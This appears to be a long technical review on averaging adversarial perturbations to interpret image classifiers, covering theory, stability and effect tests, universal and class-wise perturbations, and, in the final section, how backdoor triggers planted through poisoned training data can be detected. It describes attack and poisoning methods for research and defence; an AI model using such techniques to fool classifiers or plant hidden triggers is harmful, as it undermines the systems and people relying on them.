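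A principal direction has no sign. In the example, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ are equally good answers, since raising the second pixel helps in half of the pictures and hurts in the rest. The analyst can recover the sign by splitting the perturbations by the sign of their component along the direction, then averaging each group separately. This gives $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, each correct for the pictures in its own group.

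Chance can produce large eigenvalues too. If 1,000 perturbations of 784 pixels had random directions, the largest eigenvalue of $M$ would be about 3.5 times the average. A simple control is to compute the eigenvalues for the same number of random directions and keep only the principal directions whose eigenvalues exceed those. Even the directions that remain may not match the patterns a network uses, because eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other and the patterns may not be. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the decomposition can also return any mixture of their directions.

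Neuroscientists call this method spike-triggered covariance and use it to find several features that drive one nerve cell. Borji and Lin describe it alongside averaging, which they treat as the first-moment version, but they applied only averaging and left covariance to future work.

A few principal directions can summarise many perturbations only if the perturbations lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace of the input space. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), earlier studies had shown that they do, and that these subspaces are aligned between different networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, also reports a low-rank structure in the smallest successful perturbations at different data points, based partly on a singular-value experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Perturbations in a low-dimensional subspace can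 still average to zero, as the example shows, so these results support the use of principal directions more than the use of averages.

The same distinction between first and second moments appears in theory on classifier robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives upper limits on robustness that depend on how distinguishable the two classes are. This is measured by the distance between the class means for linear classifiers and between the matrices of second moments for quadratic ones.

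### What averaged noise estimates

Ahumada's proof covers only linear observers, but for Gaussian noise a more general statement holds for any classifier. Add noise $z$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel to a base picture $x_0$, and let $q(y)$ be 1 if the network assigns picture $y$ to class $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the noisy picture falls into class $c$ is

$$P_c(x_0) = \int q(y)\, \varphi(y - x_0)\, dy$$

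where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise. Only $\varphi$ depends on $x_0$, and the gradient of a Gaussian density with respect to $x_0$ is $\varphi$ multiplied by $(y - x_0)/\sigma^2$. Since $y - x_0$ is the noise $z$,

$$\nabla P_c(x_0) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[z\, q(x_0 + z)\right]$$

This is a form of Stein's lemma. Dividing by $P_c$ turns the right-hand side into an average over only those trials that the network assigned to class $c$:

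$$\mathbb{E}\left[z \mid \text{class } c\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{P_c(x_0)}\, \nabla P_c(x_0)$$

The average noise for a class is therefore proportional to the gradient of the noise-averaged class probability, evaluated at the base picture.

This gradient can be zero even for a pixel that affects the classification. Suppose the network accepts a picture whenever $x_1 + x_2^2$ exceeds a threshold, and the noise is centred on $x_2 = 0$. Accepted pictures then have positive and negative values of $x_2$ equally often, so the average of $x_2$ over them is zero. Its variance, however, is larger than in the noise as a whole, and this difference appears in the second moments.

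The result also depends on the noise. Borji and Lin note that the spike-triggered average is unbiased only for spherically symmetric stimuli, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every pixel meets this condition, but noise with each pixel value drawn evenly between black and white does not.

Even for a linear model with ten classes, the noise average for a class differs from its row of weights. The boundary of each class depends on the other classes, so $\nabla P_c$ mixes the row for class $c$ with the rows of the classes it borders on. Borji and Lin tested logistic regression, a linear classifier, on MNIST. Its noise maps, used as templates, classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly, while its weights classified 83.8%. Mixing could explain part of this gap, and so could sampling error in classes that received few noise images.

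Averaged gradients can estimate the same thing as averaged noise. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the network outputs for class $c$, in place of the yes-or-no decision $q$. If we compute the gradient of $p_c$ at many noisy copies of $x_0$ and average, then, because averaging and differentiation can change places,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla p_c(x_0 + z)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(x_0 + z)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[z\, p_c(x_0 + z)\right]$$

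The left side is an average of gradients, and the right side is an average of noise patterns weighted by the network's output. This equality is the best theoretical argument for replacing noise with gradients, as Borji did, but his attack does not meet the equality's conditions.

FGSM takes the sign of each gradient before averaging, so the result can have the opposite sign to the mean gradient. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +3 on a quarter of the inputs and −0.5 on the rest. The mean gradient is +0.375 and the mean sign is −0.5, so the two maps show opposite colours at that pixel. Cross-entropy also changes the weighting. It uses the gradient of $\log p_c$, which is $\nabla p_c / p_c$, so inputs to which the network gives a low probability of class $c$ count for more. If the attack takes repeated steps, it computes the later gradients on images it has already altered, which no longer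 have the distribution that the formula assumes.

### Directions built from the training data

These formulas describe what an average contains if the perturbations share a direction. Several theoretical papers ask why they should share one. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that in one setting a single vector changes the decision on almost every input. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly at right angles to each other, and each cluster carries one of two labels, $y_j = +1$ or $-1$. The classifier has one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They trained it, in theory, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The vector is

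$$v = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j \mu_j$$

with a positive scale $\eta$. Subtracting it from inputs labelled +1, or adding it to inputs labelled −1, flips nearly all of them. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, the length of $v$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, much less than the distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ between clusters when $k$ is large.

A linear classifier shows why combining the cluster centres shortens the perturbation. Let $f(x) = \frac{1}{d}\, u \cdot x$, where $u = \sum_j y_j \mu_j$ and the centres $\mu_j$ are exactly perpendicular. At the centre of a positive cluster, $f = 1$. Moving back along that centre changes only one term of the sum, so $f$ reaches zero after a distance of $\sqrt{d}$. Moving against $u$ changes all $k$ terms at once, so $f$ reaches zero after only $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is a fifth of the distance when there are 25 clusters.

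Frei and colleagues also constructed a network for the same data that has no such weakness. It uses one hidden unit per cluster, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive for inputs from other clusters. Changing the network's decision takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$. The gradient at an input points along the centre of that input's cluster. If a class has 25 equally common, perpendicular clusters, perturbations that follow these gradients have a mean cosine of about 1/25 and a coherence of about 0.2, compared with 1 for the linear classifier. Both models classify the data correctly, so coherence depends on the trained model and cannot be determined from the data alone.

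The theorem guarantees that the shared vector works, but not that an attack on a single input finds it, so it does not prove that the perturbations in a class average have high coherence. Min and Vidal (2024) showed in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the result also depends on the architecture. When they replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, the same kind of training on clustered data produced a robust network.

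The training method matters too. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied data in which each class has sparse features that resist perturbation and dense features that are vulnerable to it. They proved that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the dense features under standard training, and that adversarial perturbations of this network point in the opposite direction to those features. Training on adversarial examples strengthens the sparse features and suppresses the dense ones. This may help explain why the 2019 search for class-wise universal perturbations found no common direction in models trained on adversarial examples.

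A stronger statement about single attacks comes from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They considered a two-class network with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that are nearly at right angles to each other. An earlier theorem says that this network has a linear decision boundary. An attack on that boundary gives input $n$ the perturbation

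$$\eta_n = \epsilon\, y_n^{\mathrm{adv}}\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\| \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \right\|}$$

where $y_n^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the target label, +1 or −1, and every $\lambda_k$ is positive. Only the sign depends on the input, so all perturbations with the same target are identical. The direction is a weighted sum of one class's training images minus a weighted sum of the other's. If the weights are equal and the classes are the same size, this is the difference between the two class means. A class average that looks like a digit is then what one should expect, because the direction consists of training digits.

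MNIST is far from meeting the theorem's conditions because its digits share too many inked pixels. If all the images have the same length, the theorem requires the cosine between any two of them to be below $1/(3N)$, which is about 0.0003 for 1,000 images.

Kumano and colleagues dropped this requirement in a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). It allows any data but assumes a very wide hidden layer, in which training hardly changes which units are active for a given input. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of $x_n$ is parallel to

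$$\frac{T}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the training time and $\xi_n$ is a remainder whose length, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the training time or the number of pixels. For ReLUs, $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit is active for both images. It is always above zero and at most one half, and it is larger for similar images.

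This is close to the split into a shared part and a remainder. If $\Phi$ were the same for all pairs, the sum would be the same for every input and only $\xi_n$ would differ. Because $\Phi$ varies, the perturbation for a 3 draws more on training digits with a similar slant. How much of the perturbation is shared depends on how much $\Phi$ varies over the data, which the theorem does not determine.

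The width condition is severe in theory, since the required number of hidden units grows with the square of the number of pixels, but Kumano and colleagues found that about 100 units were enough in tests on synthetic Gaussian data. They also note that their two-layer analysis covers only low-level features, namely the training images themselves, whereas deep networks respond to more abstract ones.

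Experiments confirm that perturbations carry information about classes. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. They changed each training picture slightly towards another class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the changed pictures. Every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network still learns to classify ordinary pictures. Kumano and colleagues list test accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10.

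Most of that information may lie outside the shared part. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the test with universal perturbations, each a fixed change that works on many inputs. The best accuracy was 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for perturbations computed for each picture. The comparison is indirect because a universal perturbation comes from an optimisation and is not a class average, but it suggests that what works across pictures is a small part of what the network responds to.

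### Interference between features

Another explanation is based on how a network stores information. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) examines networks in superposition, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also partly activates others, an effect called interference.

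Their basic model is a linear network with a bottleneck. An encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ numbers, and each class $c$ reads its score from them with a vector $w_c$. They prove that, for a perturbation of limited length, the one that most increases the score of class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top} (w_k - w_j)$$

The formula again does not depend on the input, because two linear layers in a row amount to one linear classifier. In the toy task, the input has one block of values per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The direction changes the block of class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$, so an attack from class $j$ to class $k$ also alters the blocks of other classes that overlap with either of them.

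They give an example with three classes and two dimensions. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. An attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs of class 3, because $w_3 \cdot (w_2 - w_1) = 0$. If $w_3$ is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the dot product is $-\sqrt{2}$ and the attack strongly reduces those inputs. A class average for the pair would then show a large change at pixels that are evidence for neither class.

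Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks that take repeated gradient steps under a limit on the perturbation's total length. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Adding ReLUs to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger sizes. The mean of several unit vectors is at least as long as its component along any direction, so the coherence within a pair of classes must average at least 0.92 in these models.

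Other networks can also share this direction. If the internal directions of two models differ only by a rotation, the rotation cancels out of the formula, so both models have the same best attack. In the toy task, correlations between the inputs determined how similar the models became. When the inputs were uncorrelated, 5% of attacks on one model also worked on another with a different random start. This rose to 33% when the classes were correlated in pairs and to 98% when a single pattern of correlations linked them all. A shared direction in one model may therefore reflect its training data as much as anything specific to that model.

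The evidence is less direct for real pictures. The researchers trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of patches, with a bottleneck before the final scores. They measured how much each perturbation changed each class score and compared these changes with those predicted from the vectors $w_c$, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

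The narrowest bottleneck also cut the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the strongest result comes from a poor classifier. But ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept 94.5% accuracy at the same width and still showed a correlation of 0.80.

These correlations concern class scores rather than the pixels used to compute a class average. Two perturbations may both raise the ship score and lower the horse score while changing entirely different pixels, because the gradients that link pixels to scores vary from picture to picture. The transformer results are therefore compatible with low coherence in pixel space, which the researchers did not measure.

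These networks also have sources of vulnerability other than interference. As the bottleneck on CIFAR-10 widened from 2 to 10 dimensions, the average overlap between class vectors fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. When they started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the order of the classes in the bottleneck varied randomly between training runs.

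## Testing whether an average direction changes the model's output

A class average can look meaningful even if it is an accident of the sample or has no effect on the network's predictions. To rule out an accident, an analyst checks whether perturbations from other pictures give the same average. To test for an effect, the analyst adds the average to new pictures and records the predictions. The comparison between samples comes first because it uses only the stored perturbations and their labels and doesn't require running the network again.

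### Is the map stable?

The simplest check is to split the pictures at random into two halves, average the perturbations in each half and compute the cosine between the two averages. If every perturbation has length one and the mean cosine between different perturbations is $c$, two averages of $m$ perturbations each have a cosine of about

$$\frac{c}{c + (1 - c)/m}$$

With $c = 0.05$, the cosine between the two averages is 0.96 when each half has 500 pictures and 0.34 when each has 10. If the perturbations are unrelated, the cosine stays near zero however many there are. Repeating the split a hundred times shows how much the result depends on how the pictures are split. If a picture contributes several perturbations, they should all go into the same half, because otherwise the two averages are not independent.

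Agreement between the halves rules out only sampling noise, because an artifact present in both halves also makes them agree. Two halves of a set of identical blank images, for example, would agree perfectly. On black backgrounds, clipping adds the same false bias toward ink to both halves. Maps made by averaging adversarial examples agree partly because each half's average includes the mean digit.

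Shuffling the class labels tests whether the average perturbations differ by class. For example, an analyst might attack many pictures of 3s, each towards one of the nine other digits. The analyst can then compute the squared distance between each target's average perturbation and the average over all targets, and sum these distances, weighting each by the number of pictures with that target. Next, the analyst randomly reassigns the target labels among the same perturbations, recomputes the sum, and repeats this 999 times. If the real labels give a larger value than every shuffle, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. If the real value is not unusually large compared with the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the averages differ by target, though they may still be stable. When every picture has a perturbation for all nine targets, the shuffle should exchange labels only within a picture.

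A map can be stable as a whole while many of its pixels are noise, so each pixel needs its own test. The test uses only the sign of each unclipped perturbation, averaged over $n$ pictures. If the attack has no preferred direction at a pixel, the mean sign has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 pictures. The usual 5% criterion would flag any mean sign beyond 0.06 in either direction, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so about 39 of them would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 784, which raises the threshold to four standard errors, or about 0.13. At a pixel with a mean sign of 0.13, the perturbation was positive in 565 pictures and negative in 435. Correcting for all 90 maps of Algorithm II together raises the threshold to about 0.16.

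A pixel can pass this test without being important. With 100,000 pictures, the threshold for one map falls to about 0.013, so a pixel that the attack raised in only 51% of them would pass. The map should therefore show the size of the mean as well as which pixels passed.

Borji and Lin made some informal checks of this kind on their noise maps. They tried weighting the noise images by the network's confidence, or dropping those with low confidence, and found no significant difference in the maps. They also compared maps from 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million noise images, and saw the digits emerge as the sample grew. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how closely maps from two independent samples would agree.

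### Adding the average to new pictures

A stable map may still have no effect on the output. To test for one, the analyst scales the average $\bar{\delta}$ to a chosen length $s$ and adds it to pictures that played no part in computing it:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\left(x + s\, \frac{\bar{\delta}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|}\right)$$

The analyst runs the test at several values of $s$, from a barely visible change to an obvious one. At each value, the analyst records the share of pictures that reach the target class, the fooling rate (the share whose predicted class changes at all) and the change in the gap between the two class scores. The score gap is useful at small values of $s$, where the map may push every picture toward the target class without moving any across the boundary. The analyst should leave out pictures that the network already assigns to the target class, since they would count as successes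 even if the map did nothing.

These numbers are hard to interpret without comparing them to results for other patterns of the same length. A random direction is the usual baseline, but it is a weak one. In 784 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient at any given picture. If the perturbations follow the gradient, an average with a coherence of 0.22 changes the score gap about six times as much as a random direction does.

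A random mixture of the attacks is a harder baseline to beat. The analyst multiplies each stored perturbation by +1 or −1 at random before averaging, then scales the result to the same length as the class average. The resulting vector still combines attack directions, but the random signs cancel any direction the perturbations share. If the class average changes the output no more than this vector does, averaging has found a sensitive region of the input space but no direction within it.

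An averaged perturbation may change the model's output simply because it makes the picture look more like the target class. The class mean image can test this. Adding a faint average 8 to a picture makes it look more like an 8, and any accurate classifier should respond. For perturbations from a source class to a target class, the fair comparison is the mean target image minus the mean source image. If adding this difference works as well as adding the averaged perturbation, the attack has revealed little beyond what the mean images already show.

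Adding the averages for other classes to the same pictures tests whether the effect is specific to the target class. The results fit in a table with one row per map and one column per target class, where a specific map has its largest value in its own column. Subtracting the map is also a useful test. If the network responds linearly, this should push pictures away from the target class. If adding and subtracting the map both push pictures towards the target class, the response is symmetric, and averaging may have cancelled much of the direction the network is sensitive to.

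"Equal length" needs one stated measure, such as the square root of the summed squared changes or the largest change to any pixel. Two patterns that match on the first measure can differ greatly on the second. On MNIST, clipping also removes any darkening of black pixels, so the lengths need to be checked again after adding the map and clipping.

*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) used a similar design. It took 500 training images from five classes, averaged the perturbations that caused misclassification in each class, and measured how often each average fooled the classifier on 100 other images of the same class. The perturbations changed a latent factor, one number in a compressed description of the image, so the experiment did not test averages of pixel changes.

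### The sum of perturbations on ImageNet

The best-known comparison of this kind uses one perturbation for all classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change that fools a network on most photographs. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through a set of training images, skipping any on which $v$ already fools the network. For each remaining image, it computes the smallest extra change that takes the perturbed image across the decision boundary, adds this to $v$, and shrinks $v$ if it exceeds the allowed length. It repeats its pass through the images until the fooling rate is high enough.

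The perturbations fooled six networks on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images. They were computed from 10,000 training images, ten per ImageNet class, and changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared several kinds of perturbation at equal length on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. At a length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, the optimised perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the validation images, compared with 10% for random vectors.

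Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the sum of the individual adversarial perturbations, which is the same vector as their average once both are scaled to equal length. They show the sum's fooling rate only as a curve. They describe the rates of all the alternatives, including the mean image and perturbations computed for single pictures, as much smaller than that of the optimised perturbation.

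This result is discouraging for plain averages, but the experiment did not test class averages. The sum included perturbations from images of all 1,000 classes, and the attacks were untargeted, so it mixed changes between many pairs of classes. Sorting the perturbations by source and target class before summing them might have prevented some of the cancellation.

The same paper shows why the harder baseline is necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation images, scaled these perturbations to length one and found the principal directions of the collection. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with about 10% for ordinary random vectors of the same length. A class average of this length that fooled the classifier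 on 30% of the images would therefore beat the ordinary random vectors but do worse than a random vector from that span.

There are also many effective directions. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on GoogLeNet with the images in five different orders, they got five perturbations that looked alike but had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1 (angles of at least 84 degrees). These perturbations strongly affect the model's output but would fail a split-half test. A class average that is stable because of clipping can pass that test yet have little effect on the output, so both kinds of test are needed.

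Because so many directions are effective, training a network to resist some of them leaves others that still work. After the network VGG-F was trained further on images altered with a pool of ten universal perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. A second round with a new pool did not lower the rate further, leaving it at 80.0%.

The fooling rate also doesn't measure which labels the perturbed images receive. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the class that the network assigned to most of its perturbed images. The arrows led to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm had no target. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. A map meant to push images towards such a label may therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with the map.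 The table of maps and targets should include random patterns to test for this.

### Directions that belong to a class

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr explained the dominant labels differently, proposing that particular directions in the input space are tied to particular classes. They found these directions from the curvature of the decision boundary, using a procedure that averages second derivatives instead of perturbations.

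For a class $c$, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and moved each one to the nearest point on the boundary between its class and $c$. They then computed the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, of the difference between the scores for $c$ and the image's own class at that point. They averaged the Hessians over the images and took the eigenvectors of the result. A ReLU network is piecewise linear and so, strictly, has no curvature, so they measured how the gradient changed over short distances.

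A simplified case shows why curvature matters. Suppose that moving a picture a distance $s$ along some direction changes the gap between the score for $c$ and the picture's own class as

$$g(s) = -a + \tfrac{1}{2} h s^2$$

where $a$ is the initial lead of the picture's own class and $h$ is the second derivative along the direction. If $h$ is positive, the picture reaches class $c$ at $s = \sqrt{2a/h}$ and also at $s = -\sqrt{2a/h}$. The larger $h$ is, the shorter the distance. A negative $h$ makes both signs lead away from the class, and an $h$ near zero makes the direction irrelevant. If many pictures share a direction with large positive $h$, a single pattern pushes all of them into class $c$.

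For a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting one pattern of faint diamond stripes made the network classify pictures of other classes, such as a deer, as "frog". As the amount of a pattern varied, the score for a class often rose steadily on both sides of a central point. The curves for different pictures had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the effect of the pattern hardly depended on the picture. The patterns had no visible connection with their classes.

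Because of the symmetry, an attack adds the stripes to some pictures and subtracts them from others, so the pattern can cancel out in a class average. Principal directions still capture it.

Jetley, Lord and Torr suggest that the symmetry arises because contrast varies in natural pictures. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky share a label, so a network has to respond to the shape in either contrast. They name MNIST as an exception because its digits are always white on black, so a network trained on it doesn't need to learn the reverse. Averages are therefore more likely to work on MNIST than on photographs, and Borji tested his method only on MNIST.

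The network also uses these directions to classify ordinary pictures. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* describes an experiment that kept only the part of each picture lying along the most curved directions for each class. In many cases a fairly small number of these directions was enough for the network to classify nearly as well as before, while the same number of flat directions was much less useful. Restoring the most curved directions raised accuracy on training and test pictures together, so the network had not simply memorised these directions from the training set. The principal directions of a collection of adversarial perturbations gave similar results, and finding them does not require second derivatives.

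Removing these directions should therefore reduce accuracy, and an experiment with AlexNet supports this. Shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail, reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. It also reduced the fooling rate of perturbations computed for the original network from 100% to 41.65%. Making these perturbations ten times longer raised the fooling rate to 88.30%, though they were still only about 1.5% of the length of the pictures. The network had lost some of the information it used to classify but was still vulnerable along the remaining directions.

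An analyst can run a small version of this test on a class average by subtracting each held-out picture's component along that average and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy drops, and removing random directions doesn't cause a similar drop, that is evidence that the network uses the direction on ordinary pictures. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the direction, because it may have many others to rely on.

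### Adding noise maps to digits

Borji and Lin tested averages by adding them to pictures, but they averaged noise rather than adversarial perturbations. They first gave the network each average on its own. It classified every average as the correct digit except the one for 8, which it classified as a 2. This shows that the averages contain something the network responds to, but not that adding them to a real digit can change its classification.

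They then mixed the maps with test digits, using the formula

$$t = \gamma s + (1 - \gamma) n$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$, the network assigned 21% of the mixtures to the intended class, compared with 10% expected by chance. The formula, taken literally, weights the digit by 0.8 and the map by 0.2, but the text also describes $\gamma$ as controlling the map's magnitude, so the map's strength is uncertain. Adding the mean training digit at the same setting fooled the network almost every time, but people could plainly see the added digit.

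The noise maps therefore have some effect, but the 10% baseline is the rate for guessing among ten classes, not a rate measured with a random pattern of the same length. Mixing in the map and the mean digit with equal weight also doesn't make their lengths equal. A mean digit has bright strokes on black, whereas an average of many noise images is close to uniform grey unless rescaled, so part of the mean digit's advantage may come from its greater contrast.

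### Optimising one perturbation per class

An analyst who wants a direction that works on a whole class can search for one directly instead of averaging perturbations. A common method starts with a perturbation of zero, adds it to a batch of pictures, averages the gradients of the loss over the batch, takes a step and repeats. The first step follows an average gradient, much like a class average. Later steps differ because each gradient is computed with the current perturbation added to the pictures. With the usual cross-entropy loss, pictures that have already reached the target contribute almost nothing to the average, so the other pictures largely determine each step.

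In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues used such a search to show what a network associates with a label. For each target label, they drew 256 ImageNet pictures of any class and looked for one perturbation that made the network give the target an average probability of at least 0.8 across them. They limited the perturbation's length and gave extra weight to one "seed" picture, so that changing the seed would produce a different pattern. A refinement step passed the perturbation through the network's convolutional layers, kept the regions that activated them strongly, multiplied those regions by five and removed the rest.

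For the network VGG-16, the patterns contained shapes that people could connect with the labels, such as nails. Jalwana and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary networks recognize objects more as people do than noisy-looking perturbations suggest. Their argument would be stronger if they had not tuned the procedure to make the patterns clear. They chose the probability of 0.8 because it gave clearer patterns, and the refinement step concentrates the pattern in a few regions. The perturbations do change the output, because the search continues until they do, but a clear shape may be only one of many patterns that would have changed it.

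A follow-up paper, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), also controlled the source class. It computed one perturbation for each of ten pairs of classes, such as ostrich to zebra, and trained each perturbation not to affect how the network classified pictures from other classes. On validation pictures, with a largest pixel change of 15, the perturbations caused an average of between 71.0% and 86.4% of source-class pictures to be classified as the target, depending on the network. They also did this to between 24.1% and 37.1% of pictures from other classes. Since even perturbations optimised to affect one class affected others this often, a class average cannot be assumed to be specific to its class without a test.

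Untargeted perturbations computed from a single class also affect other classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that one universal perturbation for all of CIFAR-10 affected the classes unequally and had almost no effect on birds. Perturbations computed separately for each class cut accuracy to around 10% or less in every class, but they were also very effective at fooling the network on other classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, limited the effect to chosen classes more successfully by searching with separate loss terms for the classes to fool and the classes to spare.

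It is also possible to compute class-wise perturbations without any pictures. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* removes the nonlinear steps from a trained network, which leaves a linear classifier with one row of weights $u_j$ per class. The perturbation for class $j$ is

$$\Delta x_j = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i - u_j\right)$$

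This fooled the original network on 87.5% of MNIST digits and 51.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations. Fooling rates can vary widely between classes. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the overall rate was 46%, but 77 classes had rates below 20% and 37 had rates above 80%. Tests of class averages should therefore report results for each class.

The same paper tested how well a single direction can describe the boundary between two classes. It collected points on the boundaries between pairs of MNIST digits and fitted a flat surface to each set. The fit was good (a predicted $R^2$ of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network and for none in a network trained on adversarial examples. Similarly, in the random-subspace test, a random vector from the first five principal directions of the perturbations fooled the ordinary network on 36% of digits and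 the adversarially trained one on 1.7%. An average direction should therefore work better for some pairs of digits than for others, and poorly in robust networks.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly improved the search for universal perturbations or studied the subspaces that contain them. None of the recent papers described here set out to test plain class averages.

Several papers help show whether a shared direction is specific to one model. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) optimised a single noise pattern against one model for analysing tissue images, then tested it on six others. The pattern degraded the performance of all seven on a task with images of colorectal tissue. In the 2016 experiments, a perturbation computed for the network VGG-19 fooled five other networks on more than 53% of images. An analyst who wants to attribute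 a direction to one model should therefore try it on others, including a reference model. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that searching against one fixed model limits how well a perturbation generalises, and varies both the model and the data during the search. This strengthens the attack, but the resulting perturbation reveals less about any particular network.

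*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that low-dimensional subspaces of perturbations transfer well between architectures and data sets, probably because models trained on natural images learn similar low-level features. An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can then still search a small subspace.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studies models that predict how many small regions of the brain respond to a picture, and finds the pixel directions that change all the responses most. As with a class average, the effect of a step along such a shared direction on a single response equals the effect of an equally long step along that response's own gradient, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. This rule assumes small steps, and the paper notes that it may fail where the model is strongly nonlinear.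 Adding the class average at several strengths shows where the rule starts to fail, because the change in the score gap stops growing in proportion to the length of the step.

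## Comparing a suspect model with a clean one to find a planted trigger

An attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately gives the classifier a shared direction. The attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures and labels them as the target class. The trained network classifies clean pictures normally but assigns pictures with the trigger to the target class. Backdoors are a useful test of the method because an experimenter who plants a trigger knows what the class averages should show.

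### Why a trigger should appear in an average

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a trigger as a shortcut from every other class into the target class $t$. Adding the trigger moves every picture into $t$, so the smallest change that does this, $\delta_{\forall \to t}$, cannot be larger than the trigger $T_t$:

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t|$$

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed keeps the trigger small. Moving all pictures into the attacker's target class should therefore take a much smaller change than moving them into any other class.

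A targeted attack changes each pixel in whichever direction raises the target class's score. If brightening the trigger pixels raises it on nearly every picture, nearly every perturbation brightens them, and the changes mostly don't cancel when averaged. Suppose each attack moves every pixel up or down by 0.1, brightening a trigger pixel in 90% of pictures and an ordinary pixel in 55%. Both pixels change by the same amount in any single perturbation, so telling them apart requires the average change, which is 0.08 at the trigger pixel and 0.01 at the ordinary one.

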